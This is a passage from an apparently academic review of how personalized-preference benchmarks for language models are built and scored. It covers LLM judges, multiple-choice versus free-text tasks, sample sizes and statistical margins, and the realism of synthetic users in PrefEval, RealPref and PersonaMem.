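Poor predictions of satisfaction could be a weakness of language models or a difficulty that any outsider would face. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence in *From Feelings to Metrics*, a study of "vibe-testing", in which people try out models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers to coding problems, choosing the one that better suited either a beginner or an advanced developer.

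On problems with their original wording, the students agreed with the LLM judges 89.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. On problems the researchers had rewritten to fit the imagined user, agreement between students and judges fell to 50% and agreement among the students fell to 40%, with both kappas slightly negative.

Only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The students found the task exhausting, sometimes skimmed the longer answers, and had trouble judging technical preferences they didn't share. The result does show that a judge's agreement with outsiders means little when the outsiders don't agree with one another. Agreement among the LLM judges can't replace a human check. They agreed with each other on all eight comparisons, but partly because the researchers had selected items on which at least two of them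 agreed.

The best evidence that outsiders can judge the answer comes from *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026). They collected 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, where the user's behaviour showed which answer they preferred. The table shows how often different judges picked the same answer as the user. Guessing would match the user 50% of the time.

| Judge | Same choice as the user |
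|---|---|
| 18 general-purpose language models, without a profile | 55% to 65% |
| A model trained to judge, without a profile | 77% |
| The same trained model, with the user's profile | 82% |
| Ten outside annotators, on average | 83% |

The annotators saw the conversation but no profile, yet they predicted strangers' choices better than any general-purpose model did. This is strong evidence that people other than the user can judge the answer. It also suggests that much of the weakness comes from using a model that wasn't trained to judge.

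However, the 83% doesn't show that outsiders understand individual taste. In the main UXBench Pro benchmark, which draws on conversations where users gave negative feedback, about 64% of the cases involved answers that were too wordy, misread the request or left the task unfinished. Most people dislike such answers, so an outsider can often predict the user's choice without knowing anything about the user. This overlap between individual and common preferences also explains why reward models do better than chance on *Personalized RewardBench* without seeing a user's profile.

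The results for pairs that differed in style support this reading. On these pairs, the general-purpose models averaged only 54%, and giving judges the user's profile raised accuracy by 11 points on average. The profile made little difference when the better answer depended on the user's current state or underlying need. A profile helps most when both answers are reasonable and the choice between them depends on the reader.

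Two features of the study may have inflated its results. The researchers filtered ambiguous cases out of the logs, and those cases probably included some choices that only the user could have explained. The trained judge also learned from cases where a user asked for a new answer, with the later answer assumed to be the one the user preferred. Part of the judge's advantage could therefore come from recognizing regenerated answers.

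Hong and colleagues also found that personalization can look worse when the judge isn't given the user's profile. Their trained judge compared answers written with and without access to the profile. It chose the answer written without access 62.5% of the time when it wasn't given the profile, and 54.8% of the time when it was.

No user judged these comparisons, so we can't tell from them which version of the judge was right. The judge's improvement from 77% to 82% on users' real choices is a reason to trust the version with the profile. But 43% of the shift remained when the researchers substituted a scrambled profile, so a good part of the shift came from having any profile in the prompt, even a wrong one.

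### Errors that average out

A judge can be wrong about many individual users and still rank systems correctly. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, had a language model predict 500 users' ratings of films and books from their other ratings, a written summary of their tastes, or both. The predictions were off by an average of 0.6 to 1.3 points on a scale that goes up to 5, which is enough to predict that someone found a film mediocre when they liked it.

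Otero and Parapar then used the predicted ratings to rank recommender systems. Depending on the dataset and the scoring method, between 91% and 100% of pairs of systems came out in the same order as with the users' own ratings.

To see why, write the judge's average score for a system as

$$\bar{J} = \bar{S} + b + \bar{e}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the users' true average satisfaction, $b$ is the judge's bias towards or against that system, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of its random errors. If single errors are typically one point and independent, their average over 500 answers is typically about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.04 points. The bias doesn't shrink however many answers the judge grades. It does no harm if it is the same for every system, but it distorts the ranking if it isn't.

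When a judge compares recommender systems that return lists of films, little besides the films themselves can sway it, but free-text answers can sway it in many other ways. LLM judges tend to overrate personalized answers, so a model that keeps mentioning the user's tastes could gain an advantage that more data would not remove. Otero and Parapar's result is therefore more encouraging for comparisons between similar models than for comparisons between models with different writing habits.

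The result also concerns films and books that users had chosen to rate. When the judge supplied ratings for recommended films that users hadn't rated, only about 89% to 91% of pairs of systems kept their original order. The new order may be better or worse, since nobody knows what the users would have thought of those films.

### The case for a written rubric

Users' judgments can also be unreliable. Otero and Parapar cite earlier studies in which people who rated the same items twice gave inconsistent ratings. In the MyScholarQA study, one participant avoided complex proposals until the system had shown that it "understood the basics", so the choices partly reflected trust. The system highlighted passages where it had followed a proposal, and when a highlight was missing, some participants wrongly assumed that the content was missing too. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that user studies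 are imperfect and recommend combining them with automatic measures.

A user's verdict also mixes adherence with other things, such as the answer's quality, its tone and the user's mood. These get in the way when a researcher wants to know whether a model forgets preferences after 100,000 tokens of conversation. The traveller who got seasick on the swamp tour would give the itinerary a low rating even though the model remembered the preference. A rubric lets the researcher score adherence separately.

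Rubric-based grading is also repeatable. Another team can apply the same rubric and judge to a new model a year later, and anyone who disputes a verdict can check the answer against the written criterion. Few users would read 1,000 new itineraries every time a developer releases a model, and their tastes might change between releases.

For safety constraints, the written criterion is a better standard than the user's satisfaction. A user with a peanut allergy may be delighted with a list of Thai restaurants, but that isn't evidence that the list is safe, because Thai dishes often contain peanuts.

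Repeatable scores can all contain the same mistake. If the item writer treats a user's mild dislike of jazz as a strict refusal, the judge and the outside raters will all apply that reading, and their agreement will be high even though the user would disagree with them.

Researchers could find such mistakes by letting real users write or correct their own preferences, then asking them separately whether an answer respected the preference, whether it was useful, and whether they would follow it. Replies to the first question would test the judge on adherence. Comparing them with the other replies would show how often adherence and satisfaction coincide, the figure missing from the calculation at the start of this section. Such a study need not be expensive. At the $30 to $40 an hour that Balepur and colleagues paid, 21 sessions of 90 minutes cost roughly $950 to $1,260 in participants' pay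 and produced 1,044 judgments, at about a dollar each.

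## Do the two tasks give the same result?

Grading free-text answers takes a judge, which costs money and makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers without a suitable judge use PrefEval's multiple-choice task instead, and they call it an "efficient proxy" for the generation task. The argument needs three premises:

- Classification scores correlate with generation scores.
- A correlation is enough for what the researcher wants to know.
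- Classification avoids the judge's errors without adding worse ones.

### What a correlation of 0.73 can hide

Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between scores on the two tasks. They tested six models with five methods (the bare query, a reminder, self-critique, retrieval, and a prompt with worked examples of reasoning) at 12 distances between preference and query. Each data point is one model using one method at one distance, averaged over 20 topics. Models with short context windows are missing at the longer distances, which leaves roughly 210 of the 360 possible points.

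This is a strong correlation, but it leaves a lot of room for error. At ten turns, PrefEval's generation scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 30 percentage points. If the spread is similar at other distances, a straight-line prediction of the generation score from the classification score will typically miss by

$$30 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.73^2} \approx 20 \text{ points}$$

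The correlation also pools results across models, methods and distances. A reminder raises both scores and a longer history lowers both, so the scores can correlate even if a different model scores best on each task. The table shows an extreme case with invented percentages.

| Model | Classification, bare query | Generation, bare query | Classification, reminder | Generation, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
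| A | 50 | 15 | 85 | 90 |
| B | 55 | 10 | 90 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 95 | 80 |

Under either condition, classification puts C first and generation puts A first, so the correlation between the tasks is −1. Across all six points it is 0.94. To see why, let $X$ be the classification score, $Y$ the generation score and $c$ the condition. Their covariance, which determines the sign of the correlation, splits into two parts:

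$$\text{Cov}(X, Y) = E[\text{Cov}(X, Y \mid c)] + \text{Cov}(E[X \mid c],\ E[Y \mid c])$$

The part from differences between models within a condition is −17, and the part from differences between conditions is 656. The pooled correlation therefore gives almost no information about the models.

PrefEval's real results are less extreme but show some of the same problem. With explicit preferences, a bare query and about 3,000 tokens of history, the six models scored 42% to 74% in classification and 10% to 17% in generation. The table averages the two models from each family.

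| Family | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 66.5 | 14.6 |
| Mistral | 58.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3 | 45.0 | 11.1 |

Both tasks put the Llama models last. Claude leads Mistral by 8.5 points in classification but trails it by 1.7 in generation. The 1.7-point difference could easily be chance, so the generation results don't support Claude's lead in classification. To rank models by classification, a researcher needs to know how the two tasks' scores correlate across models within each condition, which Zhao and colleagues don't report.

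### Opposite answers about self-critique

The tasks can also disagree about which method works. The next table averages the two Claude 3 models with about 23,000 tokens of history.

| Method | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53 | 8 |
| Self-critique | 43 | 52 |
| Reminder | 85 | 68 |
| Retrieval | 88 | 70 |

Reminders and retrieval do well on both tasks. But self-critique lowers the multiple-choice classification score by almost 10 points and raises the generation score by more than 40, which makes free-text answers about six times as likely to pass. A developer who tested only with multiple choice would reject self-critique.

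Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher classification scores to classification being the simpler task. This explanation fits the zero-shot results but not the results with self-critique. At about 3,000 tokens, the Claude 3 models scored 93% and 91% in generation with self-critique, but 77% and 58% in classification.

The prompts may explain the difference. In self-critique, the model checks its answer against the user's earlier preferences, so the prompt also works as a reminder. PrefEval's multiple-choice question already contains a reminder, so self-critique adds less there, and the model may abandon a good guess when it can't find the preference.

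### Similar rankings, wider gaps

Guo and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with RealPref. They gave the same models the same queries as multiple-choice, true-or-false and free-text questions. The history was about 37,000 tokens long, users revealed their preferences over several sessions, and the models got no reminder. The models ranked similarly on all three tasks. In multiple choice, most scores were well above chance and close together. In free text, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were much further ahead of the rest.

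Guo and colleagues conclude that generation better separates models that use preferences unprompted from models that don't. This is plausible, but part of the wider gap may reflect style, because RealPref's awareness scale gives higher scores to answers that mention the preference. The alignment scores are better evidence for the conclusion.

The size of a gap also means little without an estimate of its noise. A one-point gap on a five-point scale and a 20-point gap in accuracy are in different units, and either could be easier to distinguish from noise. Dividing each gap by its standard error would make them comparable.

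Jiang and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the two tasks in PersonaMem-v2, though they give no coefficient. Here even the scores are close, and GPT-5-Chat gets about 46% on both tasks. The match is partly a coincidence, because random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice task. Correcting for chance lowers the multiple-choice score to about 27%. The free-text task has no 25% floor, although an answer can still suit the user by luck.

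### Training can break the link

Even if scores on the two tasks correlate among existing models, the correlation may not hold once developers train for one of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on only multiple-choice questions, only free-text questions, or a mixture. The model trained only on multiple choice scored 13.1% lower on the free-text task than the one trained on the mixture. The model trained only on free text scored 18.2% lower than the mixture-trained model on multiple choice, and 3.7% lower even on free text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions provide a steadier training signal, while the model learns from free-text questions how to write a suitable answer.

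The results in *MemFold* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show a larger divergence. The method compresses a model's notes about a user into a fixed number of vectors (lists of numbers), which the model reads in place of the notes. The researchers trained it on multiple-choice questions from the first PersonaMem, then tested it on free-text PrefEval questions without further training. The table compares this method with giving the untrained model the full history.

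| Model | PersonaMem (128,000 tokens), full history | PersonaMem, MemFold | PrefEval, full history | PrefEval, MemFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.9 | 88.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 94.4 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 89.4 | 13.6 | 15.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 70 points on PersonaMem's multiple-choice questions but only 0.1 points on PrefEval, where it still failed 86% of the questions. The multiple-choice scores alone would therefore overstate how well the model works as a personal assistant.

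The change of task is only one possible cause. The two benchmarks also have different users, topics and histories, and the training used only one of them. On PersonaMem, the untrained models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to handle a very long input or to answer in the required format. Still, these are the conditions under which a developer would want to rely on a proxy, training on questions that are easy to score in the hope that the assistant's ordinary answers improve.

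### Judge errors and guesses

Classification does avoid the judge. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's evaluations by hand and found that 5% were wrong. To see what such errors do to a score, let $p$ be the true pass rate, $a$ the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and $b$ the share of good answers that it fails. The measured score is then

$$m = p(1 - b) + (1 - p)a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 5%, a measured score of 7% corresponds to a true pass rate of about 2%, while a measured score of 50% is exactly right. In relative terms, judge errors distort scores near zero the most. The error rate must be lower on some kinds of answer, because a judge that failed 5% of good answers would give scores of at most about 95%, and GPT-4o and o1-preview got 98% on restaurants with a reminder.

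Multiple choice fits the same formula, with the model's guessing rate in place of $a$. That rate is 25% if the model picks at random, and it was 56% in RealPref's blind test. So a researcher who switches to classification to avoid a 5% error rate accepts a much higher rate of undeserved passes. The guessing rate is easier to measure, though, because it only takes a blind test, while measuring $a$ requires people to label the answers.

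Skipping the judge also saves little when histories are long. In RealPref's longer tests, the tested model read about 147,000 tokens per question and wrote fewer than 1,000. The judge doesn't read the history, so if grading on three scales takes three calls of about 1,500 tokens each, it adds about 3% to the total tokens, although the judge's tokens may cost more than the tested model's. With PrefEval's shortest histories, the judge's four checks could use as many tokens as the test itself, so skipping them would save a lot.

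### What the gap reveals

A difference between the two scores is a problem for anyone who wants to substitute one task for the other, but it helps show why a model fails. Guo and colleagues suggest reading the scores together, roughly as follows.

| Classification | Generation | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| low | low awareness | the model doesn't recognize, retrieve or remember the preference |
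| high | low awareness | the model recognizes the preference but doesn't bring it up unprompted |
| any, with the preference retrieved for the model | low alignment | the model has the preference but doesn't build it into the answer |

A rough calculation can put a number on recognition without use. Let $k$ be the share of preferences the model recognizes when it sees the options, $u$ the share of those it uses when writing freely, and $\ell$ the chance that an answer passes by luck. The generation score is then

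$$G = ku + (1 - ku)\,\ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{G - \ell}{k(1 - \ell)}$$

For the two Claude 3 models at about 3,000 tokens, $G$ averages 14.6%. Their zero-shot score after 300 turns, 7.8%, is a reasonable estimate of $\ell$, because by then they rarely use the preference. Their average classification score of 66.5% gives a $k$ of 55% if they guess at random, or 23% if they guess as well as the model in RealPref's blind test. So $u$ lies between about 13% and 32%, which means the models did not use at least two thirds of the preferences they could recognize.

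However, PrefEval's multiple-choice question supplies both a suitable answer and a reminder, so the gap between the tasks doesn't show which one made the difference. RealPref's items separate the two effects better because the query is the same in both tasks and never mentions a preference. To separate them in PrefEval, researchers could add a free-text condition with a reminder.

The two tasks can also give different results because a written answer may contain several recommendations. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user who dislikes wearable technology asks how to monitor fitness progress. Models trained with two competing methods gave mostly suitable advice, such as keeping a record of workouts, but each failed because it also recommended a smartwatch or fitness tracker. Both answers ran to the 300-token limit. The MemFold answer passed, but it was only 96 tokens long, which left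 less room for an unsuitable recommendation. A multiple-choice item can't reveal this kind of error because the model makes only one choice.

The most informative way to compare the two tasks is item by item. Suppose a model passes 60% of items in classification and 30% in generation. If the 30% all fall within the 60%, the model recognizes many preferences it doesn't use. If they are spread evenly over all the items, recognizing the preference made no difference to the free-text answer, and many of the passes in one task or the other were probably luck. The averages are the same in both cases, so benchmark builders should release the result for each item.

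### How many items a score rests on

For a quick test, Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a few topics, and their public leaderboard uses only restaurants. The published scores on this topic move in steps of 1/56, so it evidently has 56 items, and a score of 7% is four passes. For a pass rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ items, the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near zero, gives a 95% range of

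$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat{p} = 4/56$, the range is about 3% to 17%. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 7% at ten turns, but one could score several times as high as another on a larger set of similar questions. The range for o1-preview, which scored 50%, is 37% to 63%, so its lead is clear.

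Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than comparing their separate ranges, because both answer the same easy and hard questions. One model would still have to pass at least six restaurant items that the other fails, and fail none that the other passes, for a standard test to find the difference significant at the 5% level. Six items are 11 percentage points. With all 1,000 explicit pairs, a score of 13% has a margin of error of only about two points either way.

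Restaurants are also harder than most topics. With a reminder at ten turns, Claude 3 Haiku passed 68% of the restaurant items and 92% on average across all 20 topics. With retrieval, Claude 3 Sonnet passed 64% of the restaurant items and averaged 92% across all topics. Adding restaurant questions would make the leaderboard more precise but not more representative.

Repeating a test measures a different kind of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues ran RealPref's main experiments once, then repeated some of them on 30% of the items. On true-or-false questions, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% ± 0.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9% ± 0.5. These small margins show that the models answer the same questions in much the same way each time, but they don't measure how much the scores would change with different questions. If the subset contained 600 true-or-false items, the choice of items alone would give GPT-5 mini's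 score a margin of about three points either way. The 13.6-point difference between the models is well outside both kinds of margin, but a two-point difference would be within the margin from the choice of items.

### One benchmark name, several tests

Researchers often reuse an existing benchmark to test a new memory method, and they may change the items, the histories, the scoring or the judge while keeping the name. In *PGMem*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system that links each thing it infers about a user to the conversations that support it. Their version of PrefEval joins 100 preference-query pairs into one growing conversation. After adding each pair, they ask its query and repeat all the earlier ones, which produces 5,050 questions.

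This set is much less informative than 5,050 separate items. The first query appears 100 times and the last only once. If $w_i$ is the number of times query $i$ appears, and the verdict on a query never changes, the test is only as precise as one with

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{5050^2}{338{,}350} \approx 75$$

independent items. Verdicts do change as the conversation grows, so the effective number is higher than 75, but it may still be far below 5,050.

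The scoring differs too. In the original PrefEval, an answer passes or fails. Choi and colleagues instead use GPT-4o mini to score each answer on four checks, worth one point each, and report the average total. The table shows their results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Check | Full history | PGMem |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids violating the preference | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Acknowledges a preference | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Avoids misstating the preference | 0.00 | 0.02 |
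| Helps | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.32 | 2.21 |

About three quarters of the improvement comes from acknowledging a preference, which the original scoring doesn't require. Under the original rules, the pass rate would still improve, from at most 14% to about 25%.

With another model, Gemma 3 1B, PGMem raised the total from 1.44 to 2.03, but the share of answers that avoided a violation rose only from 6% to 7%. A competing system, A-MEM, avoided violations in 21% of its answers but had a lower total of 1.60. Some of those answers may have avoided a violation only by being unhelpful, as 18% of A-MEM's answers were, but the total still doesn't rank the systems by adherence.

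The scores for misstating preferences are also suspicious. Taken literally, they mean nearly every answer from every system misstated a preference, even answers that apparently didn't mention one. The researchers may have reversed the scale for this check. If so, correcting it would add about one point to every total and leave their order unchanged.

Wu and colleagues changed PrefEval in other ways. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade the answers as right or wrong, and they used only the persona-driven preferences, with about 1,900 tokens per question. Their scores of 3% to 20% therefore provide little evidence about memory over long conversations, which PrefEval is best known for testing with histories of up to 100,000 tokens. These percentages can't be meaningfully compared with those of Zhao and colleagues or with PGMem's totals.

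PersonaMem scores vary in precision for similar reasons. Choi and colleagues used 589 questions with histories of 32,000 tokens. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison of methods, every score at this history length is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a test set of about 50 questions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 70% with MemFold and 68% with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, so the difference was probably one question.

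Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, because every method gets the same items and the same judge. To compare results across papers, a reader needs to know which items and histories the researchers used, whether the prompt mentioned preferences, which model judged the answers, and how the researchers turned the checks into a score. Researchers who change the scoring could also publish the original pass rate, which they can calculate from the verdicts they already have.

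### Choosing a task

Classification is useful for screening many versions of a model during development. If a version scores no better with the history than without it, it is probably making little use of the history, and the team can look for the fault before paying for a judge. A high score only shows that the version is worth testing further. Screening works best when the versions use the same prompt and method, because PrefEval's two tasks gave opposite results for self-critique.

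To rank models by adherence, a team needs free-text answers to the same items, graded by the same judge, and enough items to tell the models apart. A team that can't afford a judge could use true-or-false questions, which are harder to answer by elimination than multiple-choice questions, and treat models with similar scores as tied.

To diagnose a failure, researchers need to run both tasks on the same items, plus a blind test and a free-text condition with a reminder. No single score can show whether the model lost the preference, did not consider it, or considered it but still wrote an unsuitable answer.

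A claim about what users will experience needs evidence from free-text answers to bare queries, as in everyday use. It also needs ordinary requests, not only ones chosen to make a generic answer fail, and judgments from the users themselves.

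## Synthetic users and test data

The user is the best judge of a personalized answer, but most preference-following benchmarks have no real users to ask. Researchers used language models to create the users in PrefEval, RealPref and the first two versions of PersonaMem. Real chat histories are private, and someone reading one can only guess why the user turned down, for example, a jazz club. Researchers who invent a user know the reason because they chose it. Inventing users also gives researchers more control, so Guo and colleagues can have one user reveal the same preference in four ways, place each version in a similar history, and ask the same question every time. However, every score depends on how closely the invented users resemble real ones.

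### From one line to a life

RealPref's users began as single sentences. GPT-4.1 did the writing, and people checked the results along the way.

1. Guo and colleagues sampled 150 short descriptions of people from PersonaHub, a collection of a billion such descriptions derived from web data. One describes a devoted fan of the singer Tink who runs a music review blog.
2. GPT-4.1 expanded each description into a profile. The Tink fan became Alex, a single, middle-class man born in 1999 who enjoys live concerts. The researchers kept 100 profiles.
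3. The model wrote twelve dated life events for each user, of which eight to ten survived review. One user graduated in makeup artistry in 2011 and started a channel of product reviews in 2016.
4. It wrote twelve preferences per user, each with a reason and an event that caused it. Ten survived.
5. Using the profile, the events and one preference at a time, it wrote conversations that reveal the preference. It also wrote conversations about the user's life.
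6. From the preference alone, it wrote the test query, the four options and the true-or-false questions.

The researchers then put the conversations in date order and added filler. PersonaMem-v2 also starts from PersonaHub, but Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 and gave the users medical and mental health backgrounds. For PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues instead started from a preference and a query, then added a randomly assigned persona for the persona-driven form.

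### Preferences that follow from the profile

Guo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to write preferences that fit the user's profile but that nobody could deduce by common sense. These requirements are hard to satisfy together. One RealPref user works with makeup and enjoys experimenting with unusual looks, which a model could guess from the job. Some predictability is realistic, since people's circumstances shape their tastes. But if the writing model exaggerates the connection, the tested model can pass by relying on stereotypes.

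PersonaMem-v2 measures this directly by giving each user stereotypical, neutral and anti-stereotypical preferences. To check the labels, the researchers have GPT-5 infer from a preference alone what kind of person would hold it, then compare the answer with the actual user. The labels therefore reflect GPT-5's stereotypes, which may differ from other models' or from the facts about a population.

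The table gives accuracy by type, pooled over all tested models and history lengths.

| Type of preference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9 ± 5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6 ± 3.3 |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0 ± 5.0 |
| Unchanged over time | 40.1 ± 2.7 |
| Changed over time | 35.4 ± 10.5 |

The evidence for the 16-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences is fairly good, because the gap is much larger than the spread within either group. The evidence that changed preferences are harder is weak, because the ranges overlap. The evidence for differences between kinds of conversation, from 44.7% for therapy consultations to 32.9% for physical health, is weak for the same reason.

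Relying on what is typical of a population need not be a reasoning error if the cues are weak. Suppose 80% of people with a certain profile prefer A and 20% prefer B, and a user makes a remark that is four times as likely from someone who prefers B. The odds of B against A are then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 4 = 1$$

so a perfect reasoner would be undecided, and would get many of the users who prefer B wrong. Among real users with that profile this would cost little, because few of them prefer B. A benchmark that deliberately includes many such users makes the cost look larger. To find out whether the models are ignoring good evidence, researchers could show people the same cues and see how often they identify the anti-stereotypical preferences.

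The overall score also depends on the mix of preference types. These accuracies average 41.2% when the three types are equally common. If 80% of preferences were stereotypical and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the same models would average 46.6%.

### Users who are too consistent

RealPref gives its synthetic users' preferences a reason and a start date. One user prefers herbal tea and fruit to soda and packaged sweets because, at a beauty workshop on 21 June 2014, she noticed that sugar made her sluggish and decided to change. Many real people have preferences that vary by setting, such as herbal tea at work and soda at the cinema, and couldn't say when either habit began.

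The pipelines' filters contribute to this tidiness. Guo and colleagues removed personas that seemed rare or unnatural, such as those involving paranormal events, and then implausible profiles and preferences. In PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues removed preferences that contradicted one another. These checks catch mistakes by the model that generates the data, but they also remove some of the oddity and contradiction found in real people.

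Consistency makes inference easier. Suppose every remark that points towards a preference triples the odds in its favour, and every remark that points away divides them by three. After $n$ remarks, of which $c$ point away, the odds have changed by a factor of

$$3^{\,n - 2c}$$

Four consistent remarks multiply the odds by 81, but if one of the four points the other way, the odds are multiplied by only 9. A model that does well with consistent users may therefore be much less certain about real ones, even when they make just as many remarks.

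Nobody has measured how much this inflates RealPref's scores. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic users may not capture how complex and unpredictable human behaviour is. They describe RealPref as a controlled diagnostic test, not a full simulation of users, and suggest following real people on a chat platform over time.

### Conversations built around the clue

When GPT-4.1 writes a RealPref conversation, it is given the user's preference and writes both sides. The prompt specifies that the assistant in the conversation knows nothing about the user, but the preference still leaks into the assistant's lines.

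In the published gym example, the assistant supplies part of the preference before the user does. The recorded preference describes gym workouts as "monotonous and uninspiring". In the version that spreads the evidence over several sessions, the user opens by asking for tips for someone who gets bored easily. The assistant replies that staying motivated is hard, "especially if you find traditional routines monotonous", although the user hasn't yet complained about routines.

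In the version with stylistic hints, the user wonders how people drag themselves onto a treadmill. The assistant answers that gym routines "can become a bit mechanical" compared with dancing. A tested model that misses the user's hint can still read the assistant's interpretation of it. This may be one reason only two of six models did significantly worse on stylistic hints than on plain statements made during a longer conversation.

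Researchers could reduce the leak by having two models write the conversation and giving the preference only to the one playing the user. They could also let a model write ordinary conversations from a profile and then look for evidence of preferences, though they would lose some control over what each conversation reveals.

The filler can make the clue stand out too. RealPref's filler contains no personal information, so almost anything personal in the history is potentially useful. The filler that extends PersonaMem-v2 histories from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens consists of coding and mathematics problems. Models can easily ignore a mathematics problem when a user asks about dinner, which may be why removing this filler did not significantly improve accuracy. A fairer test of length would add personal conversations irrelevant to the query.

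PrefEval's filler chats come from real people, which makes them more varied. But language models helped write the preference dialogues, which may therefore differ in style from the chats around them.

### One model family in four roles

PersonaMem-v2 depends heavily on one family of models. GPT-5 wrote the data and voted on which questions to keep. Jiang and colleagues then tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat graded every free-text answer, including GPT-5-Chat's own. Using three copies reduces random errors but not any bias they share.

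Each role could affect the scores of GPT-5 models, though not always in their favour.

| Role of the GPT-5 family | Possible effect on GPT-5 models' scores |
|---|---|
| Writes the cues | higher, if related models read GPT-5's hints more easily |
| Filters the questions | lower, because the filter removes questions GPT-5 can answer without the history |
| Grades the answers | higher, if the judge favours answers like its own |

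The benchmark results can't show whether these effects cancel or add up, because the tested models all come from OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues could find out by having people and another company's judge model regrade a sample of answers, and by testing other companies' models on the same items.

PrefEval has some of the same overlap, since Claude 3 Sonnet helped write the items, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. The 5% error rate that Zhao and colleagues found by hand doesn't show whether the errors favoured Claude. RealPref separates the roles more. GPT-4.1 wrote the items and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, and Guo and colleagues tested neither model. They also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro regrade 2,000 answers from other models, and its scores correlated at 0.855 with Claude's. One overlap remains, because GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which did best on free text, come from the same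 developer as GPT-4.1.

Checking items with a second model can also reveal less than it seems to. In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the synthetic material and then audit the finished items, which passed 96.6% of its checks on average. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the same audit and agreed with GPT-5.5's verdicts 89.1% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the high pass rate isn't specific to one judge.

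If both figures cover the same checks, GPT-5.5 failed 3.4% of them and the two models disagreed on 10.9%. Opus must then have failed at least

$$10.9\% - 3.4\% = 7.5\%$$

of the checks, more than twice as many as GPT-5.5. Depending on how far their failures overlapped, kappa lies between about −0.05 and 0.35. The audit may still have caught many faulty items, but it is weak evidence that the two models agree on which ones are faulty.

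### What training on invented users teaches

Researchers also use benchmark data to train models. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. Mistral-7B generated the training answers itself, with a reminder to follow the preference and no filler between the preference and the query. The researchers then inserted up to ten turns of filler between the two before training.

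On the new topics, the trained model did better with a bare query than the untrained one did with retrieval. Training on conversations with ten turns of filler also improved its performance at 70 turns. The model seems to have learned to do unprompted what it could already do when reminded. The new topics and longer conversations make this good evidence of a real skill, although the same process produced all the items. The training data can't teach the model when to set a preference aside, because every preference in it applies.

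The skill carried over unevenly to implicit preferences. On 56 restaurant questions, Zhao and colleagues report that training raised the pass rate from 1.79% to 55.36% (1 pass to 31) when the preference came up in a persona-driven dialogue, but only from 3.57% to 14.29% (2 passes to 8) when the user revealed it through choices. Training apparently helped the model use plain remarks, like the librarian's mention of gluten, more than it helped it interpret choices.

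For PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 18,000 questions about users who don't appear in the test. One version read the full 32,000-token history. Another read it in chunks, kept notes of at most 2,048 tokens, and answered from the notes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6 | 46.2 |
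| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, its own notes | 55.2 | 60.7 |

A small model therefore beat GPT-5-Chat by 8 to 15 points. Its lead over the best GPT-5 model is less clear, because GPT-5-mini was among the leaders. The paper reports 37% to 48% for frontier models in one place and 40% to 55% for GPT-5 variants in another.

Some of the improvement probably reflects real skill. Free-text questions have no answer options to exploit, and the model wrote its notes before seeing the query, so it had to decide which details about the user were worth keeping. In one example, the notes include an interest in cooking and a mild pollen allergy.

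But the model could also have learned patterns in GPT-5's writing. The training and test users come from the same pipeline, where each conversation is written to reveal a preference. A model can learn that a detail slipped into an email is probably the one to remember. This would be less useful outside the benchmark, because real emails are full of details that reveal no lasting preference. The multiple-choice questions may also contain patterns that a model can exploit. Chandak and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick answers without seeing the questions, and PersonaMem-v2's filter removed only questions whose answers GPT-5 could guess.

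The model may also have learned to write answers that GPT-5-Chat scores highly, since GPT-5-Chat graded the free-text answers in both training and testing. The trained models' lead over GPT-5-Chat is larger in free text than in multiple choice, which fits this explanation. However, a version trained only on free-text questions, where GPT-5-Chat provided all the rewards, did worse on free text than the version trained on a mixture.

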